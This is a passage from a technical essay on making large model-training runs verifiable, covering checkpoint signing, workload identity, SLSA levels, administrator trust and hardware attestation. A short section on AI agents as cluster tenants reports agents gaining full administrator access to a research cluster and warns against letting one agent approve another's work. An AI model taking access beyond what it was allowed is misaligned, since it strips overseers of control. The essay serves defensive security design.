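These estimates assume that storage can supply the data fast enough. In Lablup's cluster, restarts read from storage at about 150 gigabytes a second on average, which would deliver 5 terabytes in just over half a minute. *What Broke & Why* measured writes to network storage at about 50 megabytes a second, and at that speed moving 5 terabytes would take more than a day.

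Even a 12-minute delay matters when a job restarts automatically. In Lablup's cluster, automatic retries came a median of 11 minutes apart. If the pretraining job crashed just after saving a checkpoint, it could try to resume before the signing service had finished hashing the files. The platform could go back to the previous checkpoint and lose an hour of work on 512 GPUs, or delay the restart until the hashing finished. It could also have each rank hash its own piece and send the digest to the signer during the save. Each piece would be about 10 gigabytes and take around 9 seconds to hash at the serial speed in the table.

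GPUs could shorten this further. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes splitting each block of numbers into chunks, hashing them in parallel on the GPU, and hashing the resulting list of hashes on the CPU. Gan and Ghodsi's GPU code computed SHA-256 hashes 1.1 to 30 times as fast as a CPU, but the largest model they tested was 8.6 gigabytes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) estimates that a GPU could check terabytes in seconds under ideal conditions, though the much slower link between CPU and GPU memory could limit the speed.

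Sentry can also sign on the GPU, which it does by copying the private key into GPU memory. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the signer is trustworthy, but in a training job the researcher's code runs on the same GPU. The ranks should therefore compute only the digests and leave the signing to the platform.

Storage also limits how long the company can lock its checkpoints. Keeping all 720 would take 3.6 petabytes, more than the roughly 2.25 petabytes Lablup's storage system can hold. The company could keep only the final checkpoint, those it tested and those from which the job resumed, and let the lock on the others expire after a few days. The list of digests would still cover all 720.

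### Extra workers

Torchrun's agents find one another at an agreed address, a step PyTorch calls rendezvous. If the researcher has allowed the number of machines to vary, another machine can join during the run, and torchrun restarts the workers to include it. The scheduler's record would still list the 64 machines it allocated.

PyTorch's security policy warns that the library's distributed features accept connections from anywhere, send messages unencrypted and run the work they receive without checking it. Anyone with network access can therefore run code with the privileges of the account that runs the training. On a shared research cluster, this could include every other researcher with a running job.

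The platform therefore has to supply the authorization that PyTorch lacks. A release job should run with a fixed number of machines on a network that no other job can reach. To connect to the rendezvous address, a machine should have to present a credential that the platform issued to this job. Each time the group forms, a component outside the job should compare the group's members with the scheduler's current allocation and send the result to the signer. If a researcher gives up some machines, the allocation will be smaller, but the members will still match it. The job should stop if the group includes a member that the scheduler never allocated, because the next checkpoint will include that member's results.

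## Signing with the identity of the workload

Before a machine joins a job's workers, it should present a credential that the platform issued to that job. This credential, called a workload identity, replaces a stored password or key. A program can also use it to get a signature, so nobody has to guard a long-lived signing key. But as the TanStack attack showed, any code in the job that can reach the credential can sign with it.

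*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* describes an industry meeting where workload identity emerged as a central gap. Participants said it is hard to trust an artifact without knowing which workload ran the build, and they complained of inconsistent identity tokens and unclear identity models. Only ten practitioners took part, but the complaint fits training clusters. One training process can have a Linux account, a Kubernetes service account and a cloud role at once, and it may be able to sign with any of them.

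### From identity token to log entry

Most platforms issue identities as OpenID Connect (OIDC) tokens, which are signed statements of the issuer (the platform), the subject (the holder's identity), the audience (the service the token is meant for) and the expiry time. Sigstore runs Fulcio, a certificate authority that accepts these tokens, and Rekor, a log of signatures.

Suppose a program on the company's cluster wants to sign the final checkpoint. Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* and Sigstore's *Security model* describe the process:

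1. The platform gives the program an identity token addressed to Sigstore.
2. The program creates a key pair in memory and signs the token's subject with the private key, which shows that it holds that key. It sends Fulcio the token, the public key and this signature.
3. Fulcio downloads the issuer's public keys and uses them to check the token. It then checks the program's signature.
4. Fulcio issues a certificate that ties the public key to the token's subject and names the issuer. It also adds the certificate to a certificate log, which is separate from Rekor.
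5. The program signs the checkpoint's digest, or a provenance record that contains the digest, and throws the private key away.
6. The program sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, which adds them to an append-only log with a signed time.

The certificate is valid for 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*. A verifier who checks the signature a year later only needs the time recorded in Rekor to fall within those 10 minutes. The verifier's map of trusted signers identifies each signer by an issuer and a subject instead of a key.

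When a checkpoint has many files, the program signs a list of their digests. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that the model-signing tool then puts the signature, certificate and log entry in one file that can be stored beside the weights. For large models, hashing has to come before the certificate request, because the certificate would expire during the 12 minutes that one fast machine needs to hash a 5-terabyte checkpoint.

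### What the certificate proves

A valid certificate and log entry show that some program with a valid token for that identity signed that digest during a particular 10-minute window. This relies on Fulcio treating a valid token from a trusted issuer as sufficient proof of identity, an assumption Sigstore states. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, makes a similar point that when pipelines sign their own output, the signature is only as strong as the credential behind it.

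They also warn that attackers often get credentials by exploiting the application that holds them. In a training job, the researcher wrote the application and needs no exploit. If the platform mounts a signing token in each of the pretraining job's 64 pods, the training script or a framework callback can read the file and sign a record with a forged dataset digest. The signature, certificate and log entry would be authentic, but the record would be tenant-falsifiable.

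How much the certificate covers depends on the issuer. Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio* lists the details that Fulcio copies from each kind of token. A GitHub Actions token contains the repository, workflow and commit. GitHub supplies these, so code that steals the token can't change them. This helps explain why, according to SLSA, npm's L2 provenance reliably ties a package to its repository and build system even though the build's own code can reach the token.

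A Kubernetes token gives a verifier much less useful information. It identifies the namespace, service account and pod, and Fulcio puts only the first two in the certificate's name. A training pod's certificate therefore contains nothing about the code, image or data, and two jobs under the same service account get certificates with the same name. Everything else in the record would come from the researcher's script.

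The Coalition for Secure AI describes three types of claim about a model: that it has a certain digest, that a certain process produced it from certain inputs, and that it has some property, such as a test score. Each claim is qualified with "as attested by identity A". The coalition argues that attackers who want to hide their involvement have to compromise several parties, such as the infrastructure that makes the model and the infrastructure that signs. This argument fails when the job holds its own signing token. Fulcio will issue a certificate to whatever code presents the token, so the TanStack attackers needed to compromise only the build.

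The coalition also suggests that consumers reduce their trust in an identity that has made a false claim. This is a useful deterrent when the identity belongs to one person or service, but a weak one when a whole research team runs its jobs under the same account.

A verifier with a loose rule can accept signatures from the wrong workload. A sample policy from Teleport, which makes access-control software, uses a pattern that accepts any workflow on the main branch of any repository in an organization. A similar pattern for a training cluster would accept signatures from a researcher's job as well as from the official signing service, so the verifier's map should give the signer's full name and its issuer.

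### Identities from Kubernetes and the clouds

On Kubernetes, the kubelet requests a token from the API server and places it in a file in the pod. A pod can have several tokens, each with its own audience and lifetime. The API server signs them, and under the design in Kubernetes' *KEP-1393* it can publish its public keys so that services outside the cluster can verify the tokens.

Sigstore's documentation lists hosted Kubernetes clusters on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud as accepted issuers. A cluster that the company runs itself needs more work because Fulcio has to reach the issuer to download its keys, and the issuer may be an internal cluster address, as in the sample token in Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho's draft.

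Two settings decide who can sign on such a cluster:

- Fulcio accepts only tokens whose audience is "sigstore", and Kubernetes administrators can restrict the audiences that a pod may request. If they deny this one to research pods, the training code loses the ability to sign through Fulcio but keeps its other tokens.
- Someone who can create pods in a namespace can normally run them under any service account there. A signing service therefore needs a namespace of its own, or a researcher could start a pod with its identity.

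Cloud providers usually issue identities through a metadata service, a fixed local address where programs on a machine can request credentials. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho point out that a service that identifies callers only by their machine gives the same identity to any process on that machine. On rented machines that run Slurm, every researcher's job might therefore be able to sign as the machine.

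An earlier version of Sigstore's model-signing instructions lists identities for automated signing, all of which belong to CI systems except Google Cloud's service accounts. AWS was slower to offer a general identity token. In November 2025, AWS (2025) announced that workloads could exchange their AWS credentials for signed tokens that outside services can check. Sigstore's list of accepted issuers covers AWS only for hosted Kubernetes clusters, so a certificate authority would have to add support for these newer tokens.

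In the AWS design, customers can control which workloads may request a token and for which audiences, so an operator of managed training jobs can allow the signing service's role and refuse the training job's role. According to AWS, CloudTrail records every request, so an auditor can compare the log entries with the signatures the service should have made.

### How SPIRE identifies a process

SPIFFE, the identity standard that Tekton's developers chose for signing results, can distinguish between processes on the same machine. SPIRE, which implements it, has a central server and an agent on each machine. Red Hat's *Zero Trust Workload Identity Manager* and Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho's draft describe its two checks, the first on machines and the second on processes:

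1. Each agent proves to the server which machine it is running on. This is node attestation, and it can rely on evidence such as a document that the cloud provider signed.
2. An administrator registers entries on the server. Each entry pairs an identity, called a SPIFFE ID, with selectors, which are conditions that a process must meet.
3. A process asks the agent on its machine for an identity. It needs no password. The agent collects facts about the process from the kernel and the cluster software, such as its user ID or its pod's labels.
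4. If the facts match an entry, the process receives a certificate or a signed token that contains the SPIFFE ID.

The selectors describe the account a process runs under and where it runs, but not what the process has done. If an entry requires the approved container image, a shell that a researcher opens inside that container would also match, and so would any other code the training script loads. Someone with root access to the machine could imitate any process on it.

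SPIFFE tokens also need some preparation before an outside authority will accept them. Fulcio requires every token to include its issuer and time of issue, which the SPIFFE standard leaves optional. OpenAI and Anthropic, which let customers use SPIFFE tokens in place of stored API keys, require both as well. According to Anthropic's instructions, SPIRE adds the time automatically, but an administrator has to configure the issuer. Sigstore's documentation lists only one SPIFFE issuer, a container registry, so a company that wants certificates for its own SPIFFE IDs would normally run its own Fulcio.

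### Whether Slurm can issue an accepted identity

Slurm can create identity tokens, but no outside authority could safely accept them. According to the SchedMD documentation, Slurm creates tokens only with HS256, which uses the same secret key to create and check tokens. To let Fulcio check Slurm's tokens, the company would have to give Fulcio the key, and whoever has the key can act as any user on the cluster.

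The contents are also unsuitable, because a Slurm token must include a username, a creation time and an expiry time, but need not include an issuer, audience or job number. Users can create their own tokens at any time unless an administrator disables this. Slurm supports RS256, which uses separate private and public keys, but only for checking tokens made by another system.

SPIRE can fill the gap. An agent on each Slurm machine can identify processes by their Linux account. The design for a release partition already requires a separate account for each release job, so each job would get a distinct identity. On a research partition, an entry for a researcher's account would cover every job that the researcher runs.

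| Source of the identity | What it names | Who can check it | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | Namespace, service account and pod | Anyone who can get the cluster's public keys | As requested, within the administrators' limits |
| SPIRE | The SPIFFE ID that an administrator registered | Anyone who can get SPIRE's public keys | 5 minutes in the IETF draft's example |
| AWS | The workload's AWS identity | Anyone, with the keys that AWS publishes | As requested, within the customer's policy |
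| Slurm | The user | Only someone with the secret key | 30 minutes by default |

A Slurm site can sign provenance without giving its jobs an identity. The separate signing service described for Slurm runs on its own machine, which can get an identity from a cloud provider or from SPIRE.

### Three places for the signer

| Placement | Location of the key or token | What the signer can observe | Highest SLSA level |
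|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the job | In the memory and files of the training containers | The whole training loop, but the researcher's code can change the values it reads | Build L1 |
| Beside the job, on the same machine under another identity | In a process that the researcher's account can't read | The image, processes, mounts, shells and written files on that machine | Build L2, or L3 with a strong enough barrier between the two |
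| In the control plane | On a separate machine or in a key management service | The request, edits, machines, restarts and times, but not activity inside the machines | Build L3, if the platform also isolates jobs and records outside influence |

In its announcement of version 1.0 of the model-signing tool, Sigstore suggests that frameworks such as PyTorch could sign a model automatically inside the job whenever the training code saves it. Like a signed launcher record, such a signature would expose later changes but wouldn't reach L2. Sigstore describes trusted provenance for machine learning as a future step.

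The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication. The earliest point is inside the job, but a signature made there is the weakest evidence of how the model was trained. Signing early is compatible with stronger evidence if the job signs a statement of the checkpoint's digest and the platform signs a statement about the code, data and machines that produced the checkpoint.

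Having the platform issue the job's token doesn't by itself raise the SLSA level. SLSA treats a customer's machine that receives signing credentials from the platform like one that contributes information to the provenance, so the machine has to meet the requirements too. A training pod with a signing token can't meet them while the researcher controls its code.

A signer that runs beside the job might be a background program that the infrastructure team installs on every machine. An extra container in the training pod is not separate enough, because Kubernetes assigns a service account to the whole pod and its containers normally share that identity. A separate pod or a system service under its own account is better.

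This signer can detect problems that the control plane can't, such as a mount that silently failed or a process that replaced a checkpoint. But it has the same two weaknesses as a Slurm epilog that signs. Each copy observes only one machine, and a researcher who escapes from a container on any of the 64 machines could take that copy's token and sign as the recorder.

Ordinary account separation is enough for L2 if researchers have no root access, but L3 requires more. In the talk *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, Mishaev, an engineering director at GitLab, warns that container isolation is not platform isolation. A stronger arrangement would run the job in its own virtual machine and keep the signer outside it.

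GitLab, whose CI system runs builds for software projects, places the signer in the control plane. According to Mishaev, after a job finishes, GitLab's backend writes the provenance from its own records of the source, commit and machine. It then signs the provenance through Fulcio with the platform's identity token, which the job can never access. By his test, a system has reached L3 if an attacker who fully controls a build job still can't produce an attestation that verifiers would trust.

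GitLab's first attempts at provenance added 30 to 90 seconds to a pipeline, and tuning cut this to about 15. That delay can annoy developers who build many times a day, but it is negligible next to a 30-day run. Mishaev also advises teams to move signing out of the job before restricting what builds can download. A training team could follow the same order, since moving the signer affects one service, while cutting off the network affects every researcher's scripts.

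A workload identity inside the job is best used to authenticate reports to this signer, such as the digests that the ranks compute. Each rank sends a token addressed to the signing service. The service reads the pod's name and unique ID directly from the token and can check that the pod belongs to the job. Fulcio would leave both out of the certificate's name. The recorders on the 64 machines can report the same way under their own identities. If an attacker steals one of these tokens, Fulcio will refuse it because it has the wrong audience.

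### Tokens that last minutes and runs that last months

A short-lived token issued on the first day of the pretraining job will have expired by the thirtieth. Long-lived tokens are simpler, but the one in the Kubernetes example in Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho's draft, which expires 365 days after its creation, is addressed to the cluster's own API server, so Fulcio would reject it. They also advise that a token should never outlive the workload it represents.

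The platform usually solves this by renewing the token in the pod before it expires. Renewal limits how long a stolen copy works, but code inside the job can still read a fresh token at any time during the 30 days.

A copied token can also remain usable after its pod is gone. Kubernetes can tie a token to a pod and invalidate it when the pod disappears, but a service can detect this only by querying the API server. Fulcio checks the token's signature with the issuer's public keys and doesn't query the API server. After a machine failure, someone could still use a token copied from the dead pod to get a certificate until the token expired, so any token addressed to Sigstore should expire within minutes. The signing service is inside the company's network and can query the API server about every report.

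A signer in the control plane avoids most of the difficulty because it needs a token only when it signs. If the pretraining job saves a checkpoint every hour, the service can sign each list of digests as it arrives and get a new certificate each time, 720 in all. Each log entry shows that the checkpoint existed by a certain time, so a researcher could no longer rename week-two weights that the service had already signed and pass them off as the final checkpoint. The timestamps show the order in which the checkpoints appeared, but not how many training steps the job had completed.

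The log can also reveal the use of stolen credentials. In the TanStack attack, both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, because a test found a problem after the stolen token had been used. SLSA estimates that an alert on releases from failed runs could have shortened the exposure by hours. The company can run a similar check by comparing the log with the signing service's own list of jobs. An entry under the service's identity that matches no saved checkpoint means that somebody else has signed as the service.

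Signatures have to remain checkable for as long as people use the model. Participants in the S3C2 meeting said key rotation and the long life of stored artifacts were continuing problems. Keyless signing removes the need to rotate each signer's key, but the verifier still needs the certificate and the proof of time. According to Mishaev's slides, GitLab's stored attestations expire after two years. A team that releases weights should keep its own copy of the signature file with the weights.

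### Logs for models that are still secret

Rekor's public log is a poor place to record signatures for an unreleased model. Each entry contains a digest, which doesn't reveal the weights, but it also shows the signer's identity and the time. If the company signed every hour, a competitor could work out when the run started, paused and ended. If the company uploaded the full provenance, the entry might also contain the names of datasets and the number of machines. The log is append-only, so the company couldn't remove any of this later.

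Skipping Rekor is not enough to keep a signing identity secret, because the public Fulcio adds every certificate it issues, including the name of the identity, to its own public log. Secrecy also requires a private certificate authority. GitHub does this for private repositories, which use its own Sigstore instance, while public ones use the shared public service (*Artifact attestations*). According to GitHub's *Introducing Artifact Attestations* (2024), private repositories replace the public log entry with a time signed by a timestamp authority, which proves that the signature was made during the 10 minutes the certificate was valid. SLSA recommends transparency logs for detecting stolen keys, and timestamp services where a log isn't appropriate.

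A company can run its own Fulcio instance and list the issuers that the instance should accept. GitLab's *Sign artifacts and container images with self-hosted Sigstore* warns that each issuer's address has to match exactly, including any trailing slash. Anyone who can edit this list can add an issuer of their own and may be able to obtain certificates in the signer's name, so they belong to the trusted set. The private setup in a SUSE guide lets people sign with Kubernetes service-account tokens that they create from the command line. On such a system, anyone who can create a token for an account can sign as that account.

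A private log gives weaker protection against the company's own staff. Sigstore warns that if nobody outside monitors its logs, misbehavior by Fulcio or Rekor might go undetected. In a private installation, the same few engineers may run the signer, the certificate authority and the log. The company can reduce this risk by regularly sending an outside auditor the log's signed head, a single hash that covers every entry. The hash reveals nothing about the model, but the auditor could use it later to detect whether anyone had rewritten earlier entries.

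When the company releases the model, it can sign the weights again in the public log. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends an attestation at publication in addition to the one from training. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog, using the OpenSSF format. The signature shows customers that the weights are the ones NVIDIA published, but not how NVIDIA trained them. A company could link its public attestation to the private training record by including the record's digest in the attestation. A customer or regulator who received the record later could then confirm that it existed on the day of release.

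## Dividing trust among cloud provider, infrastructure team and researchers

A regulator who receives the company's private training record can confirm that it existed on the day of release, but not that the engineers who ran the signing service filled it in truthfully. Keeping the signing token away from the researcher's code does not solve this problem, because somebody still administers the signer, the machines and the storage.

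An administrator can forge the record or tamper with the run. More people can tamper with the run, because that takes only access to a machine or a storage folder, while forging the record takes access to the signer.

### Who holds which power

The table describes a release run in which researchers have no administrator rights and a separate service signs the provenance.

| Power | Company's own cluster | Company's scheduler on rented machines | Fully managed service |
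|---|---|---|---|
| Define and submit jobs | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |
| Change the scheduler and its logs | Infrastructure team | Infrastructure team | Cloud provider |
| Log in as root on the training machines | Infrastructure team | Infrastructure team | Cloud provider |
| Change a machine's memory from outside its operating system | Infrastructure team, if the cluster uses virtual machines | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
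| Replace files in checkpoint storage | Infrastructure team | Infrastructure team and cloud provider | The company's cloud administrators and the cloud provider |
| Use the signing key | The signing service's administrators | The same | The same, until providers sign their own records |
| Open the hardware | The company's data center staff | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |

On the company's own cluster, one infrastructure engineer with root access could swap a checkpoint or change a training process's memory, and the signer would then sign a record linking the approved request to the altered weights. An engineer who also administers the signing service could sign any record without tampering with the job. A researcher needs an administrator's help, a stolen administrator credential or a software flaw to forge the record.

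Renting the machines adds the provider's staff to the people who could act alone. A hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into virtual ones, normally has access to everything in a virtual machine's memory. A provider employee who controls it could alter the training without an accomplice in the company. If the signing service runs on the same provider's machines, that employee could also take its signing token and forge the record. If the company instead runs the signing service on its own premises or with a second provider, the employee would need an accomplice to forge the record but could still tamper with the run alone.

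A managed service takes root access away from the infrastructure team. The company still has to sign the provenance today, so the administrators of its signing service can forge a record alone. The provider's staff can alter both the run and the job record that the signing service copies. If the provider signed the provenance, nobody at the company could forge it without the provider's help.

### Why the answer depends on the verifier

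If the verifier is the company's own deployment team, which wants to know whether a researcher trained on the approved data, it can reasonably trust the infrastructure team to sign. The infrastructure team has little stake in any one researcher's results, and the deployment team already relies on it for the machines that serve the model.

A customer is in a different position, because the researcher, the infrastructure engineer and the signer's administrator all work for the company whose claim the customer wants to check. The record still protects the customer from a rogue researcher and from anyone who alters the weights after signing, but not from the company itself, since a manager could direct all three employees.

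*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) lists reasons for a regulator to want more than a developer's word. A developer might train a model on the safety tests it will have to pass, or get one model audited and deploy another. Competitive pressure also gives honest developers a reason to under-report how much training they did and how many unplanned changes they made. In the pretraining job, an infrastructure team acting on instructions could leave such changes out of the record, and it would still pass every check in the company's own verifier.

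A verifier can record this difference in its map of trusted signers. The deployment team might trust the company's release cluster at Build L3, while a customer trusts the same key and builder.id only at L1.

An outside assessment can raise the customer's level. Under SLSA's guidance on assessing platforms, an organization can assess itself or seek certification from a third-party auditor. It should publish the evidence for a self-assessment but can keep evidence for an auditor private, which suits a company that doesn't want to describe its cluster to competitors. However, an auditor examines the controls at one point in time and may miss somebody bypassing them weeks into a run.

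A signature from the cloud provider would let outsiders rely on a second party, but only for facts the provider can observe. If the company runs its own scheduler on rented machines, the provider could confirm that the company had 64 eight-GPU machines for 30 days, or 368,640 GPU-hours. A company that told a regulator it had used half as much would contradict the provider's record. The provider cannot observe the dataset, so the company could falsify that part without the provider's help, even if both signed. If the company is its own cloud provider, the second signature does not come from an independent party.

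### Controls on administrators

One way to compare arrangements is to count how many people would have to cooperate to produce a false record. With no controls on administrators, a single administrator is enough. The usual controls raise that number, though each has a gap.

Using separate administrators is the cheapest way to divide trust. The engineers who run the cluster should have no access to the signing service, and the engineers who run the signing service should have no root access to the training machines and no right to submit release jobs. On a public cloud, this means putting the signing service in a separate account run by different people. The split keeps cluster engineers from forging records. It doesn't stop an engineer with root access from changing the run itself, so root access needs its own control.

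Two-person approval can supply it. On a release cluster, a repair could work like this:

1. An engineer asks for root access to one machine and gives a reason.
2. A second engineer approves the request.
3. The access system issues a credential that expires after an hour or two.
4. The access system reports the session to the signing service, which lists it in the job's provenance.

At the failure rate on Lablup's cluster, the pretraining job would stop about eight times in 30 days, so the approvals would take little time. When a failure happens at night with one engineer on duty, the company could let that engineer in alone and record the session as unapproved in the provenance, so the verifier can decide whether to accept it. The same approval rule should cover changes to the signing service's code and to the policies that protect release jobs, since these can affect every later record.

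Two-person approval fails if one person can act as both approvers. The administrator of the company's login system may be able to reset both engineers' accounts, and so belongs to the trusted set even without access to the cluster. Approvers can also get into the habit of approving everything. The deployment team may count two engineers who report to the same manager as two people, but a regulator who suspects the manager would have little reason to.

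Logs expose abuse after it happens, as long as the person who commits it can't edit them. Each machine should therefore send its log entries, as it writes them, to a system that another team or an outside auditor runs. An engineer with root access can't change entries already sent but could stop the program that sends them, so the receiving system should expect a regular signal from every machine and report any missing signal to the signing service. Someone also has to review the logs. For the pretraining job, the most useful routine check is to compare the approved sessions with the actual ones.

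SLSA's guidance on assessing platforms suggests asking under what circumstances the control plane fails to produce provenance for a finished build. An administrator could cause this failure deliberately, for example by taking the signing service offline before a run ends, and then ask the deployment team for an exception. The team should refuse unsigned weights even when the explanation is plausible. If the signing service has kept its own copies of the job's records, it can sign late.

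### Researchers who also run the cluster

In a small company or university group, the people who train the models often administer the machines too. A researcher with root access is both tenant and administrator, and an assessment has to treat them as an administrator. This tenant can change the signer's code or take its key, so the group's provenance supports only Build L1, whatever software the group installs.

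Giving each person separate accounts for research and administration is worthwhile because it limits the damage from a mistake, a stolen research password or a malicious package in a training script. It doesn't protect against a researcher who has both passwords.

Better options take the signer, or the root access, away from the people who train:

- A department outside the group, such as central IT or a security team, can run the signing service. The group could no longer forge the record, but its members could still tamper with their own runs as root.
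- Two groups can administer each other's clusters during release runs. This costs no money, but a group has to wait for its neighbors when a machine fails.
- The group can do the final run on a managed service, where none of its members has root access to the machines, and keep its own cluster for experiments.

Two-person approval is weak in a group of three or four because the second approver is likely to be a coauthor of the model. If none of these options is practical, the group can publish its record as L1. A truthful L1 claim is more useful to a verifier than an L2 claim that depends on a researcher not using the root password.

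### AI agents as tenants

An AI agent that writes and submits a batch script is a tenant in SLSA's sense, whether a researcher or another agent asked for the job.

Build L2 relies partly on tenants' fear of being fired, but that threat doesn't deter AI agents. A cluster that accepts jobs from agents should therefore rely on technical barriers, as L3 does. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 its agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

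Each agent should have its own account, with fewer permissions than the person who started it. If an agent works under a researcher's account, the record will name the researcher as the submitter, and nobody can separate the agent's edits from the researcher's. If an agent works under an administrator's account or maintains the cluster's configuration files, the verifier has to trust it in the same way as the infrastructure team.

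An agent's approval shouldn't count as the second person's. Two copies of one model are likely to miss the same problem, and whoever controls the instructions for both could get both approvals. Agents can still usefully read the logs, since missing an entry leaves the record no worse than before.

### How hardware attestation removes parties

Administrative controls make it harder for a trusted person to cheat. Hardware attestation aims to make some of those people irrelevant to the record, by having a chip report what software a machine is running. The process has four steps:

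1. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash, of the software it loads.
2. The chip puts the measurements in a quote and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The quote can include a fresh random number from the verifier, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
3. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes of software it has already examined.
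4. If they match, the verifier lets the machine join the job or receive its secrets.

A trusted execution environment can isolate a virtual machine from its host. Intel's version, TDX, encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host can't reach. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes this as removing the hypervisor from the trusted computing base. AMD's SEV-SNP provides similar protection. On the company's rented machines, this would prevent a provider employee from altering training from beneath the operating system.

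The customer must still place some trust in the provider, because its staff can touch the machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that confidential computing environments defend against attackers who work through software, and that manufacturers have given up some resistance to physical attacks to keep overhead low. The survey therefore describes products such as Azure's and Google Cloud's as collaborations between a hardware vendor and a cloud operator. These products help a lot against a single dishonest provider employee, but less against the provider as an organization.

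On the company's own cluster, attestation could help an outsider more than it helps the company. A regulator could check that all the training machines ran an agreed software image with no administrator login. The infrastructure team would still own the hosts but couldn't enter the virtual machines undetected. The regulator would have to examine the image first, because a matching hash shows only that the machine ran that image, which could contain a back door left by its builders.

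Attestation doesn't remove the need to trust the researcher, whose code runs inside the protected environment. The training callback could still report the forged dataset digest from there.

### SLSA's draft Build Environment track

The Build Track takes the integrity of the build environment on trust. SLSA's draft Build Environment track, as it stood in February 2026, tries to fill that gap and separates three components that a verifier might otherwise lump together:

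- The control plane assigns each build to an environment and checks the evidence about that environment.
- The host interface is what the platform uses to request new environments, either a hypervisor or a container orchestrator such as Kubernetes.
- The compute platform is the host system and hardware underneath. It may belong to a different organization.

When a company runs its own scheduler on rented virtual machines, its scheduler and signing service are the control plane, and the host interface and compute platform belong to the cloud provider. The draft has three levels above level zero.

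| Level | Requirement | Whose tampering it exposes | Whom the verifier still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BuildEnv L1 | The machine or container image has signed provenance, which the platform checks before using it | Anyone who alters the image on its way to the cluster | The whole platform, including the cloud provider |
| BuildEnv L2 | The host interface measures each environment as it boots, and the platform checks the result before assigning a build | Someone with stolen administrator credentials for the build platform | The control plane and the cloud provider |
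| BuildEnv L3 | Trusted hardware also measures the host interface | Malicious software or administrators on the provider's hosts | The control plane, the hardware manufacturer and anyone with physical access |

The evidence at L2 must be tied to a particular job, so a build agent (the program that the platform places in each environment to run the build) obtains the quote and signs a statement binding it to the build's unique ID. On a training cluster, slurmd or the kubelet could act as the build agent. The L2 protection also depends on the image's producer disabling the provider's maintenance software, which would otherwise let someone with stolen credentials log in after the check.

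Build Environment (BuildEnv) L1 requires a platform at Build Track L2, and BuildEnv L2 requires one at Build Track L3. A shared research partition that can't isolate a researcher's jobs from one another therefore can't get past BuildEnv L1, regardless of its chips.

Several parts of the draft are a poor fit for large training jobs. Every level above zero requires a hosted platform. The draft leaves bare-metal environments, where jobs run directly on physical machines, to a possible future version, but many Slurm clusters work that way. The draft also classifies a container orchestrator as a host interface and notes that it might need modifications to produce the attestations. On a company's own Kubernetes cluster, the same engineers may run the control plane and this host interface, so an L2 quote would come from the team whose tampering it is meant to detect.

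The largest gap concerns jobs that span machines. In February 2026, the draft's section on distributed builds contained only the word "TODO". A revision that SLSA's contributors were considering that April drops the heading and puts no rules in its place. A team that wants to apply the track to the pretraining job has to work out for itself how to combine 64 quotes into evidence about one build.

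The SLSA revision defines the trusted set more clearly, listing the control plane, the build agent, and all software in the image or installed later by a job as trusted at every level. It also asks L3 platforms to include the results of their environment checks in the build's provenance, so a verifier wouldn't have to collect them separately. But at L3 it only strongly recommends trusted execution environments and accepts a simpler security chip, so two L3 platforms could offer quite different protection against the provider's staff.

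Both versions mention a possible L4 that would check integrity while a build runs. This would help a 30-day job, because a quote from day 1 describes only the software the machine booted with and would not show a malicious package that the job installed after a restart on day 12.

### What the prototypes have measured

Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel Labs built their Atlas prototype into Kubeflow. A companion container hashes the pipeline's inputs and outputs, and a separate service collects evidence from Intel TDX. Atlas signs the combined record with a key generated in the protected environment and stores it in an extended version of Sigstore's Rekor log. Each record also includes a hash of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through earlier stages.

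In tests that fine-tuned a BERT language model and a reranker (a model that sorts search results), Atlas added less than 8% to training time, mostly for generating the records. At that rate, it would add up to 2.4 days, or about 29,500 GPU-hours, to the pretraining job. This estimate is rough because the tests were preliminary, the models were small, and the time needed to generate records may not grow in proportion to the length of a run.

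Spoczynski and colleagues leave distributed training to future work. The protected environments on different machines would have to attest to one another, and the system would have to verify the messages between them. They also name weak attestation support in GPUs as an obstacle, and note that older job schedulers often lack the detailed monitoring that Atlas needs. Operators of Slurm sites would have to build that monitoring first.

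The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the startup Mithril Security developed AICert, the system that Aguirre and Millet describe. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found on most server motherboards. The TPM records hashes of the firmware, boot software and critical system files, so changing any of them changes the hashes. AICert then binds the training code, data and final weights to these hashes.

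In 2024, AICert worked only for fine-tuning, on Azure's GPUs, with data publicly available online. No third party had audited it, and its developers published no measurements of its cost. AICert relied on a virtual TPM, which the cloud provider supplies in software. By the logic of the Build Environment track, that corresponds to L2, where the verifier still fully trusts the provider. AICert could therefore give a regulator evidence against a dishonest developer, but not against Microsoft. The developers planned to support Azure's confidential GPUs next.

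### Attestation across GPUs and machines

Newer GPUs close part of the gap that Atlas left. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips have a confidential mode that extends the protected environment from the CPU to the GPU. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the CPU supplies a quote for the virtual machine, the GPU supplies its own report, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the evidence passes the check. The hardware encrypts the link between CPU and GPU. On a machine with several GPUs, it also encrypts NVLink, the fast connection between them.

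Checking this evidence is quick enough that time is not the main obstacle to attesting a large job. *PAL\*M* (2026) tests a proof of training for GPT-2 on one Hopper GPU in a TDX virtual machine, and its attestation step took about a second. At that speed, checking all 512 GPUs in the pretraining job would take about nine minutes per start if done one after another, or seconds if done in parallel.

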